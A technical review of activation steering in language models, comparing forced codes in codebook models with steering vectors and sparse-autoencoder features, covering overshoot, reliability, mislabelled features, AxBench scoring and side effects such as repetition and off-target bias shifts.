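| Cosine between active codes (ρ) | Length of the usual sum | Eight copies relative to the usual sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 times as long |
| 0.1 | 3.69 | 2.17 |
| 0.25 | 4.69 | 1.71 |
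| 0.5 | 6.00 | 1.33 |

The real ratio is probably below 2.83, because the active codes all resemble the same activation and so tend to resemble one another. If each has a cosine of 0.5 with the activation and they are otherwise orthogonal, ρ is 0.25. Tamkin and colleagues don't report these cosines, but anyone could measure them in the released models.

The excess grows with k. If codes are perpendicular, the sum of k copies of one code is √k times as long as the usual sum of k different codes, so the same intervention would overshoot by a factor of 8 in a model with k = 64. With k = 1 there is no overshoot, because one code replaces one code. The state swaps therefore avoid this problem, which affects the topic experiments.

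The component along the topic code also grows more than the total length does. If the other codes are perpendicular to it, this component is 1 when one of the eight active codes is the topic code and 8 when all eight are. The map from an attention codebook to the residual stream is linear, so with eight copies the head writes eight times what one copy would, and nothing else. This never happens in training, because the model always selects k different codes. Later layers therefore receive an unfamiliar input, although only 4 to 11 of the 384 heads produce it.

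The higher hit rates from replacing all eight codes could thus come from the stronger topic signal, the loss of the head's other information, or both. Two further settings would help separate these causes: replacing all eight codes but shrinking the result to the usual length, and keeping one copy of the topic code while deleting the other seven.

### What a codebook does to a small push

An operator can also add a steering vector to a codebook model, and then the codebooks affect its strength. Take a codebook with k = 1 and two codes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The activation is (1, 0.5), and the operator adds (0, α) just before the codebook. (The example leaves out the layer normalization that real codebooks apply first.)

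| α | Activation after the push | Output of the codebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| 0.4 | (1, 0.9) | (1, 0) |
| 0.6 | (1, 1.1) | (0, 1) |
| 5 | (1, 5.5) | (0, 1) |

The output does not change until α passes 0.5, where the second code becomes the more similar one. It then changes all at once, so the codebook amplifies a push that is just large enough, and a stronger push has no further effect. A vector added immediately after the codebook would avoid this, at least until it reached the next codebook.

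In the larger language model, each codebook has 10,000 codes, of which eight are active. As a push grew, it would cross many thresholds, and each crossing would usually change only one of the eight active codes. Across hundreds of codebooks, these steps might be small enough to look like a smooth curve.

There is evidence of absorption from image models. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, trained six kinds of autoencoder, which compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. One kind, the VQ-VAE, replaces the compressed values with the nearest of 512 codes. The team moved one compressed dimension at a time between −3 and 3 and measured the squared change in the rebuilt image. These are the average effects:

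| Images | Standard autoencoder | VQ-VAE | VQ-VAE as a share of standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 8.23 | 0.17 | 2% |
| CelebA | 15.86 | 2.27 | 14% |
| MPI3D | 4.72 | 1.68 | 36% |
| 3DShapes | 22.85 | 9.42 | 41% |
| SmallNORB | 3.40 | 1.82 | 54% |

The VQ-VAE's effect was nearly zero only on dSprites, although Roy and colleagues describe it that way for every dataset. On the others, the codebook absorbed part of the push, and the comparison may exaggerate how much. Training keeps the standard autoencoder's compressed values close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the sweep covers most of their range. The VQ-VAE has no such constraint, so the same sweep could be a relatively small push. Roy and colleagues suggest that swapping one code for another would be a better intervention for such models, and Tamkin and colleagues had already done this in language models.

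A transformer would not fully absorb a push on its residual stream, because codebooks are applied to the outputs of heads or MLP blocks and the stream itself bypasses them. Suppose the stream is (1, 0.5), and a block passes what it reads straight to the codebook above. Without steering, the block writes (1, 0), and the stream becomes (2, 0.5). If we add 0.4 to the second coordinate, the block still writes (1, 0), and the stream becomes (2, 0.9). The full push stays in the stream, but the block doesn't react to it. If we add 0.6 instead, the block writes (0, 1), and the stream becomes (1, 2.1). Compared with no steering, the second coordinate is 1.6 higher and the first is 1 lower. In the model with codebooks only on attention heads, the MLP blocks also respond to the push, without snapping.

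### Ordinary models resist small pushes too

Thresholds also appear without codebooks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping their length constant, and measured the resulting change near the end of the network. In six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, small rotations had little effect and larger ones had a much stronger effect. Researchers call the range where the effect stays small an activation plateau.

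*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes a similar pattern when activations move gradually from those of one prompt to those of another. The output hardly changes while the activations stay within a region, then changes sharply when they cross its boundary. Untrained models have no such regions, and the boundaries get sharper with more training and in larger models. Different regions tend to correspond to prompts with different meanings.

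An ordinary model therefore behaves a little as if it had a soft codebook, though its plateaus are not perfectly flat and the operator has no list of regions to choose from. The plateaus are still a reason to doubt that a continuous α gives smooth control, and they may contribute to the sudden flips in steered text. They are more pronounced when more layers lie between the push and the measurement, so a vector added early should meet more resistance than one added late.

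Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suspect that plateaus suppress the interference between features that share dimensions. If so, the model should respond more readily to a push along one real feature than to a mixture of two. They tested this by fitting

(x₁/t₁)^p + (x₂/t₂)^p = 1

where x₁ and x₂ are the sizes of the push along two directions, and t₁ and t₂ are the sizes needed along each direction alone to produce a set response. If p = 2, mixtures have no disadvantage. For the directions for wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.40. An equal mixture must then reach 75 percent of both thresholds, instead of 71 percent at p = 2, so it has to be about 6 percent larger. Across 318 pairs of difference-of-means directions the average p was 2.42, while random directions gave 2.03. The model does treat the concept directions differently, but the difference is small.

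### Features as points or as directions

Whether one length per code is enough depends on how networks represent features. Chris Olah describes the view behind steering vectors in a piece on linear representations in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He proposes that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity, so the vector's direction represents the meaning and its length the degree.

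A codebook selects codes by angle alone. The activations (1, 0.5) and (10, 5) select the same codes, so if Olah is right, the codebook discards the overall intensity. A change in the strength of one feature relative to another can still change the codes, because it changes the angle.

Tamkin and colleagues defend treating features as points partly because a larger magnitude can mean either a stronger feature or a more confident network. They add that one direction can hold several features. Suppose a later part of the network applies softmax to three scores, x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7, where x is the distance along a direction. The first score is highest when x is below 1, the second between 1 and 2, and the third above 2. Increasing α along this direction would produce three different concepts in turn rather than more of one.

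Their other argument is that small weights can hide information. A sparse autoencoder trained to keep its weights small may still leave many of them slightly above zero. Researchers who look only at the strong features can miss information that the network passes through the weak ones. An inactive code contributes exactly zero, so it can't carry hidden information.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tested this idea by restricting feature weights to 0 or 1. They worked mainly with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. They measured how well a language model could use a written description of a feature to tell where it was active. In a model with 135 million parameters, binary features scored as well as continuous ones or better. But the binary features reconstructed the MLP output less accurately,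 and some were active extremely often. The most frequent was active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, whereas no continuous feature was active on more than 10 percent. Binary features lost their advantage when the scores were weighted by how often each feature was active.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information moved from small weights into these frequent features. But in a single run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, binary features scored higher even after weighting, at 0.80 against 0.66 on one of the two tests. Quirke and colleagues also kept their language models frozen, while a codebook model can adapt to its codes. Still, a few codes in one of the TinyStories models are also active extremely often, so they would be a sensible place to look for hidden information.

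An experiment by Lindsey, reported second-hand in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), gives the points view some support. Removing an SAE feature affected the model much more than doubling it, even though both change the activation by the same distance. Weakening a feature did almost as much as removing it. A feature therefore seems to need roughly its normal strength to have its effect, and to gain little from more. Larger increases may still matter, since Templeton and colleagues usually needed values well above the normal range to steer Claude.

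### Can codes express degrees?

The main objection to treating features as points is that properties such as sentiment come in degrees. Tamkin and colleagues share this concern, but reply that a network could combine codes, even across nearby tokens, or learn a separate code for each level. They also note that the codebook models perform well despite the constraint.

The reply is plausible for the model, which can combine codes in any way that training rewards. It is less helpful for an operator who wants a mildly positive review, because they have to discover which combination means "mildly positive". The published codes don't show whether such degrees exist. One code in the Wikipedia model responds to evaluative words, and its examples include an attack that "progressed well" and high-water marks rated "excellent". This code alone doesn't separate good from excellent, though codes in other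 heads might. The performance argument is also weak, because average accuracy could hide a loss on fine distinctions.

A point can, however, have an adjustable strength. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide a frozen model's activations into thousands of regions, each with a centre μ and ten directions of local variation. To steer, they move the activation x part of the way towards a centre:

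x ← (1 − α)x + αμ

Moving x = (1, 0.5) toward the centre μ = (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.75) at α = 0.5 and (0, 1) at α = 1. Setting α = 1 does what forcing a code does when k = 1, except that it overwrites the residual stream itself. Since α stops at 1, the activation can't overshoot the centre, whereas eight copies of a code can add up to a vector far longer than usual.

The local directions allow finer changes within a region. In one region for genres of fiction, moving towards the centre promotes words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance", while separate local directions favour fantasy, television or detective stories. A broad concept can also spread over several regions. Of 670 regions examined, 61 percent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. This resembles the suggestion that a codebook model might use several codes for one graded property.

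Shafran and colleagues compared this method with adding SAE directions and difference-of-means vectors, using a score that combined the presence of the concept with fluency. Moving towards a centre did better in most settings. On Gemma-2-2B it roughly doubled the median score, and on Llama-3.1-8B it raised the median by about a third, though it did worse at the earlier of the two layers tested. Prompting still beat it. The team tried 15 strengths for every centre and kept the best, so they still had to search for how far to move even though they knew the destination in advance.

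## How precisely does each method hit its target?

Even at a well-chosen strength, an intervention can miss its target. The code, vector or feature may represent something other than the intended concept, or it may represent the right concept but fail to change the output on a particular input. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) call a feature interpretable only if it is reliably active when the concept is in the input and changing it changes the concept in the output. On natural text, researchers have mostly measured how well codes detect concepts and how steering vectors affect the output, so results for the two methods are rarely comparable.

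### Codes as detectors

Tamkin and colleagues collected codes that seemed to have a simple meaning, such as years beginning with 2, and wrote a regular expression (a text search pattern) for each. They used these patterns to measure each code's classification precision. As in the state-machine experiment, they compared each code with the most precise neuron at the same recall (the share of matching tokens detected).

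Suppose a text contains 100 such years, and a code is active on 80 of them and on 20 other tokens. Its recall and precision are both 80 percent. A neuron has no natural cut-off, so we lower its threshold until it also catches 80 of the years. If it also catches 80 other tokens at that threshold, its precision is only 50 percent.

The codes' precision was on average over 30 percent higher than that of the best neurons, though it isn't clear whether this means percentage points. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is biased, because they wrote the patterns for codes that already looked meaningful. They defend it by saying they searched all 410 million neurons for the best competitor, but 410 million is the network's number of parameters, and it has far fewer neurons. A fairer test would fix the list of patterns first, then look for the best code and the best neuron for each.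 The patterns were also incomplete. The one for countries left out some countries and spellings, so it counted some correct detections by both codes and neurons as errors.

Single neurons were again the only baseline, so the result doesn't show that codes detect concepts better than steering vectors or SAE features. Regular expressions are also better suited to spelling and format, such as names starting with "B", than to the topics and attitudes people usually want to steer.

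### Codes and concepts do not always match one to one

A concept may need several codes at once. In an example from Tamkin and colleagues, codes 1 and 2 together might represent happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together represent cars. Code 1 would then be active on both happy texts and texts about cars, and forcing it alone might produce neither. Tamkin and colleagues argue that such complicated schemes are unlikely, because a codebook selects codes simply by cosine similarity. That argument applies within a single codebook, but a concept can also spread over many codebooks, as football does with 18 codes in eight attention heads. The published results don't show what each code contributes.

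One code can also represent several concepts. In the later layers of the state-machine model, for example, states with similar continuations shared codes. An operator who forces a shared code can't choose which of its concepts to evoke. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that using a larger codebook, or varying the number of active codes with the input, might help separate the concepts.

Some codes, like the code for fire in TinyStories, are active beside the relevant word instead of on it. Tamkin and colleagues write that a code for fighting may be active on "the" but not on the adjacent word "quarrel". In their printed examples, this code responds to "quarrel loudly" in one sentence, but in another, about fighting over a thread, it is active only on "the". A code for finding things is active on "showed" in a sentence where Lily shows her sister a flower she has found.

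If a code for fighting fires on a nearby word such as "the", a search pattern for words about fighting would count an error, even though the code has detected the fight. Precision measured token by token therefore understates how well such codes track a concept, and scoring whole sentences would be fairer. The offset matters little for steering if the operator forces the code at every token, but it would matter if the operator wanted to force the code only where the concept belongs.

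### How often a steering vector backfires

A difference-of-means vector comes with a label because the operator chooses the texts that produce it, but the operator can't tell from the label how the vector will affect a particular input. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measured these effects with 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about a different behaviour. One question offers the model $10 now or $100 in a week, to test whether it prefers immediate rewards.

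For each behaviour, Braun filled in both answers to 250 questions and averaged the difference between the activations at the answer token, in layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. He then added the resulting vector with α = 1 while the model answered 500 other questions, and measured

m = score of the target answer − score of the other answer

effect = m with steering − m without steering

The scores are taken before softmax. If m rises from −1 to 0.5, the effect is 1.5, and the odds of the target answer rise about 4.5-fold. A negative effect is a reversal, meaning that steering made the target answer less likely.

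Steering moved the model away from the target answer in about a third of all cases, ranging from 3 percent for some behaviours to 50 percent for others. For the six most steerable behaviours, steering raised the log-odds of the target answer by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, depending on how Braun wrote the training prompts. This multiplies the odds by roughly 8 to 23, but between 9.5 and 22.5 percent of cases still moved in the wrong direction. For the six least steerable behaviours, about half of cases moved in the wrong direction, as we would expect from a vector with no systematic effect on the choice.

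Even a tiny drop counts as a reversal in these figures, so they don't show how often steering changed a right answer to a wrong one. But they do show that a vector with a clearly positive average effect may still have the opposite effect on one input in five.

Braun's work follows that of Tan, Chanin and colleagues, who found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) that the effects of steering vectors varied greatly between inputs. They traced part of the variation to spurious biases, such as a model's preference for answering "A" or "Yes". They also found that for several concepts, a reasonable change in the prompt was enough to make a vector fail.

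Hit rates also vary in outputs longer than multiple-choice answers, which are a narrow test. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, used difference-of-means vectors to change which programming language or library a model chose. The vectors often determined the choice almost completely in CodeGemma-7B but worked less consistently in Llama 3.1 8B. Common choices such as Python and NumPy were easier to induce than rare ones such as CuPy. The vectors could often override a prompt that asked for the opposite choice. Rahman and colleagues report the overall share of programs that used the target, so a few reversals could go unnoticed.

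### What predicts a reliable vector

Braun found two geometric properties that predict how well steering will work for a behaviour. One is how closely the individual training differences align with their average, which is the steering vector. For example, if two pairs of answers give the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with it, so the same steering vector describes them badly.

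Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer reversals, but even the best were far from perfect agreement. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel out, so the individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length, their average angles from the vector would be about 60 degrees and more than 75 degrees, respectively.

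The other property is how well the activations for the two answers separate along the steering direction. Braun measures this with the discriminability index:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

d′ is the distance between the two groups' mean positions along the direction, divided by their pooled standard deviation. If the means are 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If each standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. A higher d′ was also associated with larger effects and fewer reversals.

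The lengths of the differences, by contrast, varied by similar proportions in steerable and unsteerable behaviours. Braun concludes that reversals come mainly from inconsistent directions, so choosing α better would probably not prevent most of them.

Changing the training prompts didn't prevent reversals either. Braun tried seven kinds, some with explicit instructions or five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour could be almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt was clearly better, and between 29 and 43 percent of cases reversed. Adding instructions or examples made the training differences agree much more without making the vectors more reliable, which counts against treating agreement as the cause of good steering. Braun acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, and that agreement and good steering may both result from the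 model having a consistent linear representation of the behaviour. The results also come from one model and one layer.

Forcing a code might avoid some of these failures, because it moves activations to a common point instead of moving them all by the same amount. Suppose two inputs have activations of (0, −2) and (0, 2), and both should move to (1, 0). The changes they need are (1, 2) and (1, −2), the badly matched pair from before. Adding the average change, (1, 0), moves them to (1, −2) and (1, 2). With k = 1, forcing a code at (1, 0) moves both exactly to the target, but it also erases whatever else the second coordinate represented. A single code doesn't have this advantage when different inputs need to end at different points.

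Nobody has published a measurement of how precisely each method hits its target. Tamkin and colleagues reported topic steering as overall hit rates and averaged the results of their state swaps over 500 transitions, so a few swaps could have moved the prediction away from the target state without showing up in the average.

### SAE features with misleading labels

SAE features have no preset concepts or labels. A language model usually labels each feature afterwards, from texts that activate it. Ronge and colleagues tested such labels on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. Some features worked as described. One for regret and mourning responded to words such as "grief" and "sorrow", and increasing it made the model continue a cheerful prompt about summer sadly.

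Other labels were wrong. A feature labelled as references to coffee was also active on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". When the team suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also responded to exposure in photography. In both cases, steering matched what the feature responded to, so the feature was still usable for steering despite its misleading label. A third feature, labelled as climate change, was active on more than 96 percent of tokens.

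When features had similar labels, the labels did not help in choosing between them. Layer 18 had five features for coffee, with labels that emphasized different aspects, such as café culture or drinks including wine. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each label and recorded how strongly every feature responded. The matching feature had the strongest response for only two of the five lists. The test was a poor measure of at least one feature because the terms mostly appeared without context. The feature for wine and coffee becomes active only with a phrase such as "cup of", and then it also responds to "cup of poison".

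Steering could miss its target in more surprising ways. Without steering, the model named baseball as its favourite sport. A tennis feature changed the answer to soccer at a coefficient of 1 and to tennis only at 2. A feature labelled as pigeons and airborne topics made the model name the American robin. These are individual outputs from a fixed random seed, so some of the misses may be due to chance. The team was also looking for failures, so the examples don't show how common mislabelled features are.

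A feature's label can also be right at one steering strength and wrong at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's replies to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Adding the feature's direction with a length of 500, about a third of the activation's usual length, made the model write like a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of these replies were fully coherent. At a length of 1,000, the disclaimers had disappeared, although the label suggests that adding the feature would produce more of them.

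A similar switch in Gemma-2-2B, to writing as "we", produced coherent text throughout. But Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found no other coherent switch among the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen, because the text was usually already incoherent at the strength needed to change the style.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

Even an accurate description of when a feature is active may not predict what it does to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely. They first list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction would promote if it went straight to the model's final scoring step. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they increase the feature on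 a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the listed token that now ranks highest. They then compute

P = (1 − r/V)·p

where r is that token's rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the rise in P caused by steering, and it takes only one run of the model per feature.

A feature for "primary" in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features rarely scored high on both. Early layers had mostly input features, late layers had mostly output features, and features in the middle layers tended to score low on both.

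Selecting features with output scores above 0.9 roughly doubled the number of listed tokens per steered text, from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Random selections of the same size gave no significant gain. The test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens, but the selection also improved results on the separate AxBench benchmark. Labels matter too. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports much better steering with features matched to the tags on forum posts than with the standard labels.

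How easily a feature steers doesn't show whether its label is right. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a feature whose direction has many close neighbours in the SAE can produce a given change in behaviour at a much lower strength than an isolated one. Steering along that direction presumably strengthens the neighbouring features too, so when a feature needs little strength, part of the effect may come from concepts that its label doesn't mention.

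### What an exact record adds

An operator can log exactly which codes in a codebook model were active at each token and which ones they replaced. With k = 8, each attention head's output reduces to eight index numbers. The change made by a steering vector can also be recorded exactly, since α and v specify it completely. But the activation before the change is a list of continuous numbers, which an SAE describes only approximately.

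Labels are also easier to check for discrete codes. Researchers often judge a continuous feature by the texts on which it is most active, but a random sample of the tokens on which a code is active represents all its uses. From 200 such tokens, someone could estimate how often a code labeled "coffee" is active on the word "coffin" instead.

The log covers only the parts of the network that have codebooks, which in the steered Wikipedia model excludes the MLP blocks. It also can't show that a code's label is right, because the label is someone's interpretation of the texts on which the code is active. Tamkin and colleagues chose their topic codes by reading such texts, and others have used a similar method to choose SAE features that turned out to steer badly. Forcing the topic codes did make the topics more frequent, but each test forced several codes together, so some may have contributed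 nothing. Forcing each of the 18 football codes separately on a neutral prompt, and recording which words become more likely, would show which codes produce the topic and which only detect it.

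## What else changes when a model is steered?

An intervention can produce the intended change and still damage the text, weaken the model's knowledge or shift a concept it wasn't meant to change. A codebook model is less accurate and slower on every input, even when no one forces a code, whereas a steering vector has no effect until an operator adds it. After that, it does more damage as α grows.

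### The cost depends on how often the operator steers

The codebook model that Tamkin and colleagues steered with Wikipedia topics has a loss 0.33 higher than the same model without codebooks. Suppose an operator steers a share s of all texts. Adding a vector raises the loss on those texts by V, and forcing codes raises it by F. Averaged over all texts, the two costs are

vector: s·V

codes: 0.33 + s·F

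They are equal when V − F = 0.33/s. If the operator steers every text, codes come out ahead once the vector does 0.33 more damage than forcing does. If the operator steers one text in ten, the vector can do 3.3 more damage before codes catch up. A loss 3.3 higher means that the model gives the correct token about 27 times less probability, and text of that quality would be useless anyway. So for occasional steering, a codebook model costs more on average however gentle the forcing is. (Loss is a crude measure of damage, since a model that writes about football on purpose will predict other articles less well.)

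The operator could keep both models and send only the texts that need steering to the codebook version. The ordinary model would handle all other texts at full accuracy and speed, but the two models together have about 1.07 billion parameters, compared with 410 million for the ordinary model.

Adding a vector at low strength α raises the loss very little, because the average rise is proportional to α². Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions even improved scores they were not aimed at. Reversing the vector's direction removed or reversed these gains, so they depended on what the vector represents, not just on making a small disturbance.

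### How AxBench scores a steered reply

The best-known test of what steering costs is *AxBench*, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025. A language model judges each steered reply and gives it three scores of 0, 1 or 2. The concept score C measures how well the reply includes the target concept, the instruction score I how well it relates to the request, and the fluency score F how fluent it is. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

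overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any score is 0, the overall score is 0.

Suppose an operator steers a model towards football and asks it for a soup recipe. One reply gives the recipe and mentions football throughout, but in broken sentences, so it scores C = 2, I = 2 and F = 0. The harmonic mean of these scores is 0, while the ordinary average is 1.33. If F were 1, the harmonic mean would be 1.5. If nine of ten such replies have F = 0 and the tenth has F = 1, the average overall score is 0.15, although all ten mention football throughout. An unsteered model also scores about 0, because its fluent recipes don't mention football.

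Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. The table shows results from the layer where adding vectors worked better in each model, and the average over all four settings.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (finetuning) | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
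| Full finetuning | 0.637 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (finetuning) | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned vector) | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

LoRA finetunes a model by making small additions to its weight matrices. LoReFT learns small edits to the activations without changing the weights, but Wu and colleagues group it with finetuning. The average for full finetuning covers only 20 concepts on the smaller model.

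In prompting, a second language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and this instruction goes before the request. Prompting beat every steering vector on average, and its lead was much larger on the 9B model. ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detecting and producing a concept, came close to prompting on the 2B model. Difference-of-means vectors and SAE features were far behind.

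Part of the reason was that raising the steering strength lowered the instruction score for every vector method. At the earlier layers, raising it far enough also lowered the concept score.

The test also puts vectors at a small disadvantage. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths from replies to only five instructions, then scored that strength on five others. With so few replies, a poor strength could easily score best by chance. Prompting avoids this source of error because it has no strength to choose.

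### A better result for sparse autoencoders

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial defense of SAEs. They suspected that many features had done badly in *AxBench* because their labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues had used labels written by a language model, and acknowledged that these often describe single words rather than broader ideas.

Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that people put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as cooking, law and sports. A feature matched a tag well if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. For each matched feature, they tried 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions and chose one by cross-validation, so that they scored the strength on different replies from those they used to choose it.

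On Gemma-2-9B, the features for several forums scored roughly 0.6, about what LoRA scored in *AxBench* and well above the earlier SAE scores of 0.14 to 0.19. But LoRA was the weakest of the finetuning baselines, and prompting still did better.

The features had mostly caught up with prompting on the concept score, so the remaining gap in the overall score must come mainly from fluency and relevance. Better labels fixed much of the problem of hitting the wrong target, but the side effects remained. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled" damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for production.

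It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from choosing the strength per feature. Jørgensen and Hansen write that *AxBench* used a single strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say they chose one separately for every concept. If Wu and colleagues are right, the new procedure differs from *AxBench*'s mainly in using more replies to choose the strength.

The tags may also have been easier targets than the original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only tags with at least 50 posts, and prompting also scored higher on these tags than on the original concepts. The LoRA figure comes from the original concepts, so LoRA might also have improved if they had trained it on the new ones. The result shows that SAE features can steer much better than *AxBench* suggested, but it doesn't show that they match LoRA on the same task.

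### How text turns into repetition

A steered model can break down suddenly, which these averages don't show. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B with an SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower. At a coefficient of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as though it were a large metal structure, and at 11 it wrote repetitive gibberish. No single coefficient suited both this prompt and a request for business ideas, where 8 had no obvious effect and 11 worked.

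Across 50 prompts, steering coefficients below 5 changed almost nothing. Between 5 and 10, the model mentioned the tower more often, but its text became less fluent and relevant. Above 10, it produced strings of the letter E and stopped mentioning the tower. The best coefficient was 8.5, about half the usual length of an activation at that layer.

Louapre then compared this setting with a plain instruction to mention the tower, using 400 other prompts. The steered model scored 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for relevance and 0.78 for fluency, while the prompted model scored 1.55 for fluency. The overall score was 0.44 for the steered model and 1.67 for the prompted model.

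The steered score of 0.44 is well below the harmonic mean of the three average scores, which is about 1.0. The benchmark takes the harmonic mean of each reply's scores before averaging, so many replies must have scored 0 on at least one measure. Some mentioned the tower but were broken, while others were fine but left it out. An operator who looked only at the three averages would think the typical reply was much better than it was.

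One possible cause of the repetition is a feedback loop. Once the model has written about the tower, those words activate the feature even without steering, and adding the steering vector raises the activation further. Clamping the feature would prevent this. When Louapre tried it, the tower appeared more often but fluency didn't improve, which is evidence against the loop as the main cause. Fluency did improve when Louapre made sampling less random and penalized words the model had already used. Part of the damage is therefore repetition that sampling settings can reduce, although penalizing repeated words could also interfere with text that needs repetition, such as a poem or a list.

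Steering a model's language has the same weakness. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, tried to stop small models from drifting into another language. They found a direction v that separates two languages and changed each activation by

h ← h + s·p·v

where p is the activation's position along v, measured from the average. The new position is (1 + s)p. A coefficient s of −1 removes the language component, and −5 reverses it and makes it four times as large.

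On a version of Llama with about 1 billion parameters, steering coefficients of −4 and −5 reduced language mixing most, and −5 was at the edge of the range tested. After input that switched from English to Russian, steering lowered the mixing score from 0.59 to 0.01, slightly below the 0.02 for text that was English throughout. But small changes in the coefficient could turn fluent text into repetition. Choosing the coefficient by the mixing score alone makes repetition more likely, because a reply that repeats one English word has no language mixing. Goncharov and colleagues tested only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and did not score meaning or performance on other tasks.

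### Shifts in other concepts

Steering can change a model in ways that *AxBench* doesn't measure, even when the text stays fluent and relevant. Goyal and Daumé divide the specificity of steering into three parts. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves related behaviour, so a model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests still refuses harmful ones. Robustness means that it still preserves this related behaviour when the inputs change. *AxBench* tests only some aspects of general specificity and neither of the other two parts.

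Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early attempt to measure what else steering changes. The team steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, changed little at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped steeply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the team.

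Steering one feature also affected other concepts, even inside the safe range. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10 percent and its age-bias score by 13 percent. Over the same range, a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points for the feature that was supposed to represent immigration. The texts that activated the anti-abortion feature did not seem to involve immigration, so reading them would not have revealed this effect.

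These changes were not always harmful. Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced all nine kinds of bias tested without lowering accuracy on the bias questions. A neutrality feature had a similar effect, with perhaps a slight loss of accuracy. In a preliminary comparison, prompts caused off-target changes of a similar size, so such changes are not unique to steering. The estimates are noisy because the team sampled only ten answers per question. The team also applied steering to the question as well as the answer, which may have changed how the model processed the question.

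An average can also hide which outputs steering has reduced. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares the effects of steering meant to reduce stereotypes before and after finetuning. Steering reduced the stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, but in finetuned models it mainly reduced unrelated outputs. A single bias score could improve in both cases, so it would not distinguish between them.

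Steering one behaviour can change others even when the text still looks normal. Ong and colleagues first found how far they could steer each behaviour without degrading the output, and then found many cross-effects within those limits. Detecting these effects also takes the right prompts, because testers can't tell that a model has become worse at refusing requests unless they ask for something it should refuse.

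### A wider comparison with prompting

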